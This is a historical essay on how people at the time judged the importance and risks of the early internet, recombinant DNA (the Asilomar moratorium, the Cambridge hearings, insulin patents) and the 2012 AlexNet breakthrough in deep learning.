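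Hardman's report also shows that the specialists were close to asking for something like the Web. In a keynote talk, Frank Halasz asked why hypertext wasn't "selling like hotcakes". He told researchers to develop open systems and common standards, and challenged them to build a hypertext that could handle 10,000 documents. Berners-Lee was demonstrating an open system that would eventually hold billions. But only about a dozen institutions had put information on the Web by then, and it was one of 21 demonstrations. These began in the evening, when delegates were tired. Doubt about any one demonstration was reasonable, since at least 20 of the 21 did not change the world.

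The rejection is also weaker evidence of a misjudgment than it looks. Reviewers for a research conference ask whether a paper adds to what researchers know, and the Web added little to hypertext research. The length of researchers' indifference is harder to excuse. skry attended the same conference series in 1997, when tens of millions of people used the Web, and found researchers still arguing about whether to pay attention to it.

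### Newspapers and commentators before 1995

The general press noticed the internet before most of its readers could use it. In *The Framing of the Internet by the Traditional Mass Media*, Cornish analysed the wording and metaphors of more than 900 articles from 1988 to 1995. She found that the press portrayed the internet as a dangerous new technology throughout those years, even as the public became more familiar with it. Cornish concludes that this coverage slowed the internet's spread, but an analysis of articles can't show whether their readers went online later than similar people who hadn't read them. Alarming articles may still count as recognition of the internet's importance, since journalists seldom warn the public about things they consider trivial.

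Gizmodo's *How Newspapers Wrote About the Internet in 1988* quotes at length a *Washington Post* article by Barton Gellman from 20 November 1988, written just after a virus had spread through the network. Gellman reported with alarm that links between tens of thousands of computers had let the virus travel faster than any before it. He also described people in 17 countries using the network to swap recipes, debate politics and fall in love. Kleinrock had missed this social side of the internet in 1969, but by 1988 Gellman could observe it directly.

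The largest collection of forecasts from the period is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which contains more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. They listed 200 "Internet personalities", searched books and news archives for those names, and recorded any prediction they found, whoever had made it. Elon University describes the database as a representative sample of what people thought. It is good evidence that particular hopes and fears were in print by a certain date, and it shows how widely they varied.

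The database cannot show what share of people recognized the internet's importance. The team collected only statements about the internet's future, which excluded people who had considered the subject but found nothing worth predicting, and the much larger number who had never thought about it. The team also started from names prominent enough to find in 2003. Bill Gates and the technology writer Nicholas Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The database also doesn't give a success rate, since the compilers thought it was too early to judge most of the predictions.

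### Stoll and Metcalfe

Two of the best-known wrong forecasts of 1995 came from people with long experience of networks. One was Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a hacker. In Gellman's 1988 article, he said, "Computers are for communicating now", and described the internet as a community that depended on trust. In a February 1995 *Newsweek* essay headlined "The Internet? Bah!", he dismissed predictions about telecommuting, online shopping and electronic democracy as "baloney" and declared that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" (Elon University). He also mocked the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet. Amazon began selling them online within months (Poynter, 2015).

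Stoll expected the internet to last. "I love the Internet. It's going to thrive," he told *Computerworld* in 1995, in an interview excerpted by Elon University. He misjudged what people would do with it, partly because he treated its current limitations as permanent. In *Newsweek* he objected that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople (Elon University). The first point was fair in February 1995, when secure payment had barely begun. In a 2010 comment, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later*, he cheerfully admitted that he had been wrong and said he had been writing against a tide of commentary about how the internet would solve everyone's problems. His essay was probably not typical of 1995, since he was complaining about enthusiasm that he thought was everywhere.

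Metcalfe, the student whose demonstration had crashed in front of AT&T's executives, had since invented Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers within a building. In a December 1995 column for the trade magazine *InfoWorld*, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse" (Elon University). One of his 11 reasons was that the network was already overloaded at times and providers charging a flat rate could not afford to add capacity for growth (Elon University).

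Unlike most forecasters, Metcalfe publicly conceded that his forecast, an internet collapse, was wrong. Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, describes eating the printed column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a Web conference. His test was whether users had lost a billion hours in any single outage. In the worst outage of 1996, at the online service AOL, they lost 118 million, about 12% of that. The network engineer Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, thought the forecast silly from the start, because the internet was a collection of separate providers that could hardly all fail together.

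Metcalfe never doubted that the internet was important. He, the hypertext reviewers and the computer scientist Jones telephoned all knew its faults better than most people did, but they underestimated how willing users would be to tolerate those faults and how quickly engineers would fix the worst of them. Experts may often misjudge new technology in this way, though famous mistakes alone can't show how often.

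### The boom, 1998 to 2000

By the summer of 1995 investors were already betting heavily on the internet. When Netscape, which made the leading Web browser, went public, it priced its shares at $28 and they opened at $70 (Elon University). Metcalfe predicted that the poor financial results of January 1996 would bring investors to their senses and that the search for "greater fools" to cover further losses would fail (Elon University), but investors kept covering losses for another four years.

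Between the start of 1998 and 10 March 2000, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, more than tripled. It then lost 78% of its value by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Investors had correctly recognized that the internet would be pivotal, but they badly misjudged how soon companies would profit from it.

Many of the failed companies had sound ideas. Webvan, an online grocery delivery company, went bankrupt in 2001, but two decades later such deliveries were ordinary. Online sales made up less than 1% of American retail in 2000 and about 16% in 2024. Stoll's doubts about online shopping therefore looked reasonable for several years, at least as investment advice.

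Investors also struggled to pick the winners. Netscape had lost the browser market to Microsoft by the end of the decade. In January 2000 AOL agreed to buy the media company Time Warner in one of the largest mergers in history, and the combined company lost almost $99 billion in 2002. Google was still private in 2000, and Facebook did not exist. Even Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and 2001, and took about ten years to recover.

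### The six questions

The answers depend on which moment one takes as the turning point.

| | ARPANET, 1969 to 1979 | The Web, 1991 | Commercial internet, 1995 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Its builders, then the researchers who used it, and some telephone companies | Some physicists and internet enthusiasts, but few hypertext specialists | Most of business and the press |
| How large did they think it was? | A major step in computing | To most who saw it, a simple hypertext system | A transformation of commerce and media |
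| What use did they expect? | Sharing programs and computing power | Sharing documents, mainly among physicists | Shopping, news and remote work, which was largely right |
| How soon? | Kleinrock gave no date for his "computer utilities" | Few people made a forecast | Investors expected large profits within a few years, which was often ten years or more too early |
| What harm did they fear? | Control by a few companies | A tangle of broken links | Viruses, isolation and collapse |
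| What did they do about it? | ARPA spent about 1% of its budget, and AT&T declined | The conference offered a table | Microsoft changed course, and investors overpaid |

The most farsighted of these fears was also one of the earliest. ARPA hired a small firm run by Baran, the co-inventor of packet switching, to study what to do with its network. History of Computer Communications recounts that in January 1974 the firm warned that a few companies might come to dominate packet switching, and recommended a consortium open to any newcomer. The firm was thinking of companies that carry data, though, and the companies that later dominated the internet mostly ran services on top of it. Stoll, who was suspicious of nearly everything else about the internet, was much less worried about surveillance. In a 1995 book, which Poynter quotes, he expected "simple obscurity" and the high cost of finding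 things out to keep protecting people's privacy.

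## Recombinant DNA, 1972 to 1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often from different species. Biologists now use the technique, also called gene splicing, every day, and drug companies use it to make insulin and many other medicines. The scientists who developed it quickly saw that it was important. They also worried that it might start an epidemic, so they stopped some of their own experiments until they could agree on how to do them safely, a precaution nobody had taken with the transistor or the ARPANET.

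### How gene splicing works

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. Bacteria keep most of their genes on one large ring of DNA, but many also have plasmids, much smaller loops that can pass from one bacterium to another, according to *Doomsday*, a 1977 Time cover story.

To splice a gene, a biologist cuts a plasmid and some foreign DNA with the same enzyme. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves short loose ends that stick together, and a second enzyme seals the join. The biologist then puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene as it multiplies. A single cell grows into a colony of identical cells, called a clone. If the bacterium can also read the gene, it makes the protein the gene codes for. Biologists usually used *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which geneticists knew well. Many of the early fears concerned *E. coli* because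 it also lives in the human gut.

### The experiment that Berg stopped

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that in November 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford University, proposed joining genes from different organisms and using them to mass-produce substances such as human hormones. In the same month, Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard isolated a single gene and warned the public about where such work could lead. *The New York Times* soon ran an article headlined "Playing with Biological Fire". It was Lobban's idea that led to a new industry, but journalists were unlikely to see it in a thesis proposal.

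Janet Mertz joined the Stanford laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg in December 1970. She planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli* to study the virus's genes. She described the plan at a summer course in 1971, where Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, was alarmed that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people. He telephoned Berg, who saw no real danger at first but consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter. Berg also asked Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, about it. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Crick had no comment.

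Berg's team reported in 1972 that it had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody put the product into a living cell. That year, Mertz and a colleague found that EcoRI made splicing far easier. When someone at a meeting in August asked Mertz whether she had tried her new hybrid molecules in bacteria, she said she had destroyed them because of the possible hazard.

Even leading experts did not expect the method to become so easy. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of the case's lessons for people preparing for dangerous AI, reports that the virologist David Baltimore said this completely surprised him and that he knew of nobody who had predicted it. Lobban had described much of the method three years earlier, in a department Baltimore did not belong to.

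### From a conference vote to a moratorium

In the spring of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, spliced together plasmids that carried antibiotic-resistance genes and copied the combined DNA in *E. coli*. Boyer announced the result in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a yearly research meeting. Some in the audience immediately raised possible hazards. The next morning, attendees voted overwhelmingly to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the risks, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter. By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in bacteria with Boyer and Cohen, which showed that the method also worked on animal genes.

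The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 26 July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. The group advised caution, but not a halt, in splicing other animal DNA. Cohen, Boyer and Watson signed. The group admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments.

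Science News' *Geneticists and Gene Transplants* (1974), dated the next day, called the letter "A Historic Call for a Ban on Research" in its headline. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### The rules made at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from around the world met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organizers' report, recommended that most of the research go ahead under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

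| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that seemed unlikely to cause more disease or upset ecosystems | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, restricted entry |
| Moderate | Organisms with a real chance of causing disease or ecological harm | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
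| High | Organisms whose harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

The organizers also wanted scientists to defer some experiments altogether, namely those that used DNA from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The most original of these precautions was weakening the bacteria. Biologists would disable some of a strain's genes so that it needed nutrients available only in the laboratory, and a cell that escaped down the drain would starve.

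The organizers expected to lose a vote on their draft and tried to avoid holding one. When a participant insisted on a vote, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the draft. The night before, a law professor had frightened many participants by explaining who would be liable if anyone fell ill. Many also thought the government would impose rules if they did not write their own. The vote therefore reflected fear of liability and regulation as well as fear of disease.

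### What they feared, and on what evidence

Before the meeting, scientists wrote to one another about a wide range of possible disasters. Grace collects many of them, mostly from the work of the historian Sheldon Krimsky.

- **Cancer.** Gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread through the population.
- **Untreatable infections and poisons.** Bacteria might acquire resistance to common antibiotics or make botulinum toxin.
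- **Bowel disease.** Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, worried about *E. coli* that could digest plant fibre. If such bacteria settled in people's guts they would destroy the roughage in the diet. Another scientist, Chakrabarty, thought the same bacteria might help hungry countries get more calories from plants.
- **Ecological damage.** Allan Campbell of Stanford saw a minute chance of catastrophe if genes for taking nitrogen from the air reached new species. He thought a few thousand extra cancer deaths less significant by comparison.

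The worries had some basis in fact. *E. coli* swaps genes with bacteria that cause disease. After an earlier meeting at Asilomar, held in 1973 on tumour viruses, Berg tested the blood of the people in his laboratory. All of them had antibodies showing exposure to SV40, although none was ill. Many biochemists had entered the field without training in handling germs and poured gallons of live culture down the sink. Two researchers at the National Cancer Institute had also proposed that all vertebrates carry dormant cancer viruses in their DNA. If so, even a random piece of animal DNA might be dangerous.

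The doubters mostly argued from natural selection. Bernard Davis of Harvard wrote to Berg in September 1974 that bacteria in the gut must pick up foreign DNA all the time. He reasoned that if such hybrids had any advantage, they would already be common, so those made in the laboratory would die out and endanger only the people handling them. The virologist Renato Dulbecco also expected laboratory strains to disappear from the gut. Davis was largely right, but his argument depended on how often DNA moves between species in nature, which biologists did not yet know. The organizers acknowledged in their report that hardly anyone had studied how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

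Watson is the best-known person to change sides. He signed the 1974 letter, opposed all regulation by the time of the Asilomar meeting, and later regretted supporting the moratorium. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his long campaign against laws on the research.

Cohen voted against the organizers. By his account in a later book, which Grace quotes, he saw only Watson and perhaps the geneticist Joshua Lederberg vote with him. Cohen said he objected to letting the organizers write a "consensus" statement after everyone had gone home, so his vote is weak evidence of how dangerous he thought the work was. He and Boyer also said that people were afraid to speak their minds. If so, a show of hands would understate the doubts. Cohen had a stake in the outcome, since Stanford had applied for a patent on his method three months earlier.

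Self-interest affected how scientists judged risk more generally. Berg, Watson and Singer, who helped organize the meeting, noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, said he would probably have explained away the danger if the experiment had been his own.

### The Cambridge hearings

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded. The same month, the argument reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second strictest of four containment levels. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university had announced a public meeting on the plan in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. In June a local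 weekly published a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

Vellucci knew little about molecular biology, but he knew how to provoke Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* shows him at the first hearing, on 23 June, telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. He also asked, reasonably, why work that might be dangerous should be done in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

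On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments at the two strictest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a contemporary account by a left-wing scientists' group. It later extended the halt by three months. It also set up a citizen review board. The city manager rejected proposals to balance the board between supporters and opponents (City of Cambridge (1976)), and its members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the NIH required. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban and, when that failed, voted with everyone else for the board's rules.

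Many scientists expected such rules to drive research away. But according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because the rules were clear and consistent. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to take samples from the sewer and answer the city's questions, but the industry continued to grow. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of them under any rules, so the rules are only part of the reason.

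In June 2026 actors re-enacted the first hearing in the same room. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) called the original hearing a pivotal moment that prepared the way for the city's biotechnology industry. That description is what Danto called a narrative sentence, and nobody at the hearing could have said it with confidence. But people already thought the dispute was historic. MIT was recording interviews with participants by March 1977, while Congress was still considering a law.

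### Patents and insulin

Contemporaries saw the commercial value of recombinant DNA almost as early as its danger. On 20 May 1974, two months before the call for a moratorium, Stanford announced that bacteria might eventually make insulin or antibiotics and that doctors might correct some hereditary diseases. Stanford University Medical Center's *1974 Press Release* (1974) quotes Lederberg's opinion that the technique "may completely change the pharmaceutical industry's approach" to making such substances. The scientists expected new organisms useful in medicine and agriculture "within the next several years".

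*The New York Times* reported the work at about the same time in an article by Victor McElheny, who had heard of the frog experiment from Baltimore. McElheny wrote of bacteria growing large supplies of insulin for diabetics and mentioned no hazard. Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, saw the article and called Cohen immediately. American law allowed one year from first publication to apply for a patent, and Stanford filed in November with a week to spare, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*. Without the article, Stanford might have lost patents that earned more than $250 million in royalties.

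Cohen was hesitant about patenting university research, and Berg had reservations. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods that taxpayers had largely funded. Few people at Asilomar knew about the application. Stanford said it would use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules. Yi finds little evidence that this worked, and mentions a researcher in San Francisco who, during the race to clone insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.

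Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976. In August 1978 its scientists got *E. coli* to make human insulin, and by 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly was ready to produce it for sale, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. When Genentech first sold shares in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 within minutes, although the company had no product on the market (Time).

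Supporters sometimes exaggerated the need for the technology. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote in 1977 that existing methods could not relieve a growing insulin shortage. Four years later, Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reported that drug makers could easily meet demand from the pancreases of cows and pigs. The main advantage of bacterial insulin was that it suited the roughly 5% of users who were allergic to animal insulin.

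### The feared hazards and the actual ones

The later consensus is that the research was fairly safe. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The NIH revised its rules nearly 30 times, mostly to relax them. By the mid-1990s most experiments needed no special permission, and good high schools included some of them in their courses.

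The precautions probably deserve little credit for this. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that weakened *E. coli* of the kind developed after Asilomar could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers. If engineered bacteria had been as dangerous as some feared, the weakened strains would have given less protection than expected. The rules did improve laboratory habits, which was worthwhile because natural germs were a proven danger.

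Accidents remain possible. Church told Grace that scientists had added a gene to mousepox virus expecting to make it milder, but made it deadlier. After the Soviet Union collapsed, reports emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer germs, a danger that Asilomar's organizers had deliberately left out of the conference.

### Judging a precaution after the event

Grace points out that even if Asilomar was a false alarm, the scientists were not necessarily wrong to act, because they never said disaster was more likely than not. Berg told her that the committee members thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. A small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution that will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

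The reasoning can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the chance of harm, judged on what people knew at the time, *L* the size of the loss, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* its cost. The precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an epidemic has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $100 billion, and that a $100 million precaution would halve that chance. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million, which is five times the cost of the precaution. Yet in 99 out of 100 such cases, the epidemic would not have happened even without the precaution, which would then look like a waste of money.

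When a disaster doesn't happen, that counts against the people who warned of it, but only slightly if they gave it a low probability. Suppose one scientist put the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%, and no disaster happened. The first had given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 99.9%, so it favours the second by a factor of only about 1.01. If the first scientist had said 50%, the factor would be about 2. Grace is right that those who thought the risk smallest made the best forecast, but it may have been only slightly better than the others.

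The share *r* depends on the kind of harm. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would prevent half the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they would only delay that by about a month. Asilomar's graded rules were much better suited to accidents that people could survive and learn from than to an accident that nobody could reverse.

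This defence could excuse any failed warning, so it needs a check. People who warn of unlikely disasters should state their odds beforehand, and someone should score them over many warnings. About one in a hundred warnings given odds of 1% should come true. The 1975 Asilomar report gives no odds. Berg's account of what the committee believed dates from decades later, and hindsight bias would lead him to remember less worry than he felt. But the report supports him somewhat, since it says many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

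People still disagree about whether scientists in 1975 should have known better. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risk but were sensible to be careful without data, while many of his colleagues thought they should have known. Grace notes that the two sides may be answering different questions: whether scientists reasoned badly from the facts they had, and whether they should have discovered more facts by then. She found no strong argument for safety that they ought to have accepted at the time, and tentatively sides with the majority who wanted to act. Her view seems fair for a pause of several months. The case for keeping strict rules weakened each year as safe experiments accumulated, and the NIH relaxed them.

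### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons. The organizers thought questions of values would obscure the technical ones and that scientists had little control over weapons. One working group still urged a treaty against engineered germs. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT who wanted to discuss eugenics and who would control the research, but did not invite him. They also gave little attention to commerce, although industry later did at least 95% of recombinant DNA work in the Boston area.

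The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, and Berg and Baltimore both credit it with the meeting's success. Under it, scientists agreed on rules for accidents in their own laboratories but left deliberate misuse to others. Protesters who did not accept these limits disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977, chanting "we will not be cloned".

An anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 covered much of what the first meeting had left out. The 300 participants came from six continents, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The topics included biological weapons, the economics of biotechnology, releasing engineered organisms outdoors, and AI (Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*). Participants wrote separate statements, called entreaties, instead of one set of rules, and each entreaty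 needed at least 30 named supporters to be published.

One concern was mirror life, bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. People and animals might have no defence against them. A critic in Biosafety Now's *spineless again* complained that people at the meeting agreed about this distant danger but not about experiments that make existing viruses more dangerous. The committee also kept its list of deferred experiments short in 1974 so that more scientists would accept it.

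### The six questions

1. **Who noticed?** Lobban saw the commercial use in 1969 and Pollack the possible danger in 1971. Most specialists had noticed by mid-1973, and newspapers by May 1974.
2. **How large did they think it was?** The Asilomar organizers wrote that the technique "promises to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", and Lederberg expected it to change the drug industry. Both were right.
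3. **What use did they expect?** They named insulin, antibiotics, improved crops and gene therapy, a much better list than anyone made for the transistor in 1948.
4. **How soon?** "The next several years" was accurate for insulin, which bacteria were making four years later. Gene therapy took decades to become an established treatment.
5. **What harm did they fear?** Most scientists feared accidental epidemics, which never came. Some also feared weapons, which the Soviet Union went on to develop.
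6. **What did they do about it?** Scientists gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, some of them for about two years. Stanford applied for a patent during the same moratorium, so both the fear and the hope led to action.

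## Deep learning in 2012

Deep learning is a way of training computers on examples, using neural networks with many layers. Most of today's AI, including chatbots, relies on it. Histories of the current AI boom usually begin in the autumn of 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won a contest in recognizing objects in photographs with a network now called AlexNet. Unlike gene splicing, which was new when biologists began to argue about it, neural networks dated from the 1950s. By 2012 most experts had given up on them, so they had to change their minds to recognize the breakthrough.

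### How the network learned

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights and adds up the results. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the slides for their contest talk, show a unit with three inputs, which amounts to

*x* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃,

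where the *a*s are the inputs and the *w*s are the weights. The unit then passes a simple function of *x* to the next layer. In AlexNet this was *x* itself if *x* was positive, and zero otherwise. The lowest layer takes in the colour values of the pixels, and the highest gives a probability for each possible label, such as "canoe" or "flamingo".

The weights start out random. For each training picture, a program compares the network's answer with the correct label. The program works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. Hinton and two colleagues popularized this method, called backpropagation, in 1986. AlexNet was also a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, so it can recognize a canoe whether it is in the corner or the middle.

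The computer scientist Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks about 20 years earlier, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to read cheques. The networks did badly on larger and more complex images, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, and neural networks went out of fashion. In Communications of the ACM, Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher, recalls a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference.

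Large networks needed far more labelled pictures than anyone had. Fei-Fei Li began collecting them at Princeton in 2007, although a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She paid online workers to check the pictures in her collection, ImageNet, which eventually held 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. To attract interest, Li started a yearly contest in 2010 that used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Each team's software made five guesses about every test picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

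### A gap of ten points

The winners of the first two contests had error rates of about 28% and 26%. In 2012 the Toronto team, which entered as SuperVision, got 15.3%. ISI, a team from the University of Tokyo, came second with 26.2%, according to ImageNet (2012).

Some writers give the winning error as 16.4%, which was the team's score using only the training pictures that the contest supplied. The 15.3% entry also used pictures from an earlier release of ImageNet. The 16.4% figure is fairer for comparing methods, and it is still nearly ten percentage points below the second-place team's error. The teams in second, third and fourth place were within one point of each other.

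The other teams mostly used features that experts had designed to describe edges, colours and textures, and trained simpler programs to sort pictures by those features. The Toronto team gave its network the raw pixels. The network had 60 million adjustable weights, about 1,000 times as many as a network LeCun described in 1998, but the two were otherwise much alike. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two graphics cards made for video games.

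Even Hinton was reluctant at first, according to Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough*, because he wanted networks that could learn without labels, and Krizhevsky's network needed a label for every training picture. Krizhevsky took six months to match the best existing results and another six to reach the score the team submitted.

### The workshop in Florence

The organizers presented the results in October 2012 at a computer vision conference in Florence. Li had a baby at home in California and had planned not to go, but she made the 20-hour journey after seeing the scores. She later wrote that most people in the field had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

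The organizers' slides are the best evidence of what they thought before the discussion began. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, show the best error falling from 0.28 to 0.26 and then to 0.16, so the audience almost certainly noticed the jump. But they list convolutional networks as just the latest of three "promising techniques", one for each year of the contest. They gave the Toronto team 25 minutes to speak, the same as the Oxford and Tokyo teams. Near the end, they ask whether to run the contest in 2013 and raise the question of its budget. The slides alone suggest that the organizers thought they had merely had a good year, though Li's journey suggests that she thought the result was more important.

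Krizhevsky spoke last, to a crowded room. He and his colleagues began their slides by explaining what an artificial neuron is, which suggests they did not expect the vision experts there to know. Afterwards LeCun stood up and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to a later book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), LeCun calls it a turning point for AI, a much larger claim. He was right either way, but he had invented this kind of network and had been defending it for two decades.

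Malik was there as a sceptic. He had once told Hinton that vision researchers would only be convinced by results on the realistic pictures they used themselves, and Hinton now had such results. Malik recalls that everyone was impressed but that people argued about three things:

- **Generality.** The network could say what a picture showed. It was unclear whether it would help with harder tasks, such as finding every object in a cluttered scene.
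- **Fragility.** Other groups might not be able to reproduce the result.
- **Local minima.** Training reduces the error in small steps, like someone walking downhill in fog, and can end in a hollow that is far from the lowest point. Nobody could prove that the hollow would be good enough.

These doubts were sensible. In a second task, software had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, and the Toronto team won that easily too, with an error of 33.5% against 50.0% for Oxford. But the ImageNet team later found that Toronto's lead was not consistent on the 239 categories that were hardest to locate. The Tokyo team won the third task, telling 120 breeds of dog apart, and the Toronto team did not appear in the results. A convolutional network from a Swiss laboratory had also won four image recognition contests in 2011, but on smaller sets of pictures, and most vision researchers did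 not change their methods.

### What settled the argument

Other researchers answered the question of fragility first. By July 2013 Rob Fergus of New York University was giving a talk on networks that outperformed Krizhevsky's. In his summary, *Training Large Convolutional Neural Network Models for Image Classification* (2013), he also admitted that nobody clearly understood why such networks worked so well. In November he and Matthew Zeiler reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that a network trained on ImageNet could beat the best methods on two older image collections after they retrained only its last layer.

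Evidence that the contest result extended to another task came about a year later. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) recalled that people had "vigorously debated" the result at the workshop, and tested whether it would carry over to finding objects. Their system picked about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object, stretched or squeezed each one to a standard size, and ran it through a network like AlexNet to decide what, if anything, it contained. They trained the network on ImageNet and then adjusted it with a much smaller set of pictures that people had labeled for this task. In a revised version of the paper, the system scored about 54% on a standard test where progress had been slow since 2010, compared with 33% for a well-known older method that others had refined for years.

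Malik, who had been one of the doubters, helped to settle the question by co-writing the paper. The organizers also added an object-finding task to the 2013 contest. Most of the entries used convolutional networks, including one from the University of Amsterdam, which had entered a hand-designed system the year before.

Researchers never really resolved the third doubt. Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing theoretical proof that the training method was reliable, but that students and companies could make it work in many settings, so people stopped waiting for one. He judged that the evidence had become clear "within a year or two". Many researchers had built their careers on other methods, but the field abandoned those methods quickly because anyone with the data and a graphics card could check the claim.

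### Whether the jump was big enough to notice

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* is part of a project that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It estimates how many years of progress at the earlier rate the Toronto team skipped, and counts a jump as large if it skipped more than ten. AlexNet was not a large jump by that standard, since it skipped three years measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal (1 divided by the error rate).

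The figures are easy to reproduce. The winning errors were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AI Impacts used 16.4% for 2012. The improvement from 2011 to 2012, divided by the improvement in the year before, gives the number of years' progress made in one. Subtracting the year that actually passed gives

(25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 2.9 years.

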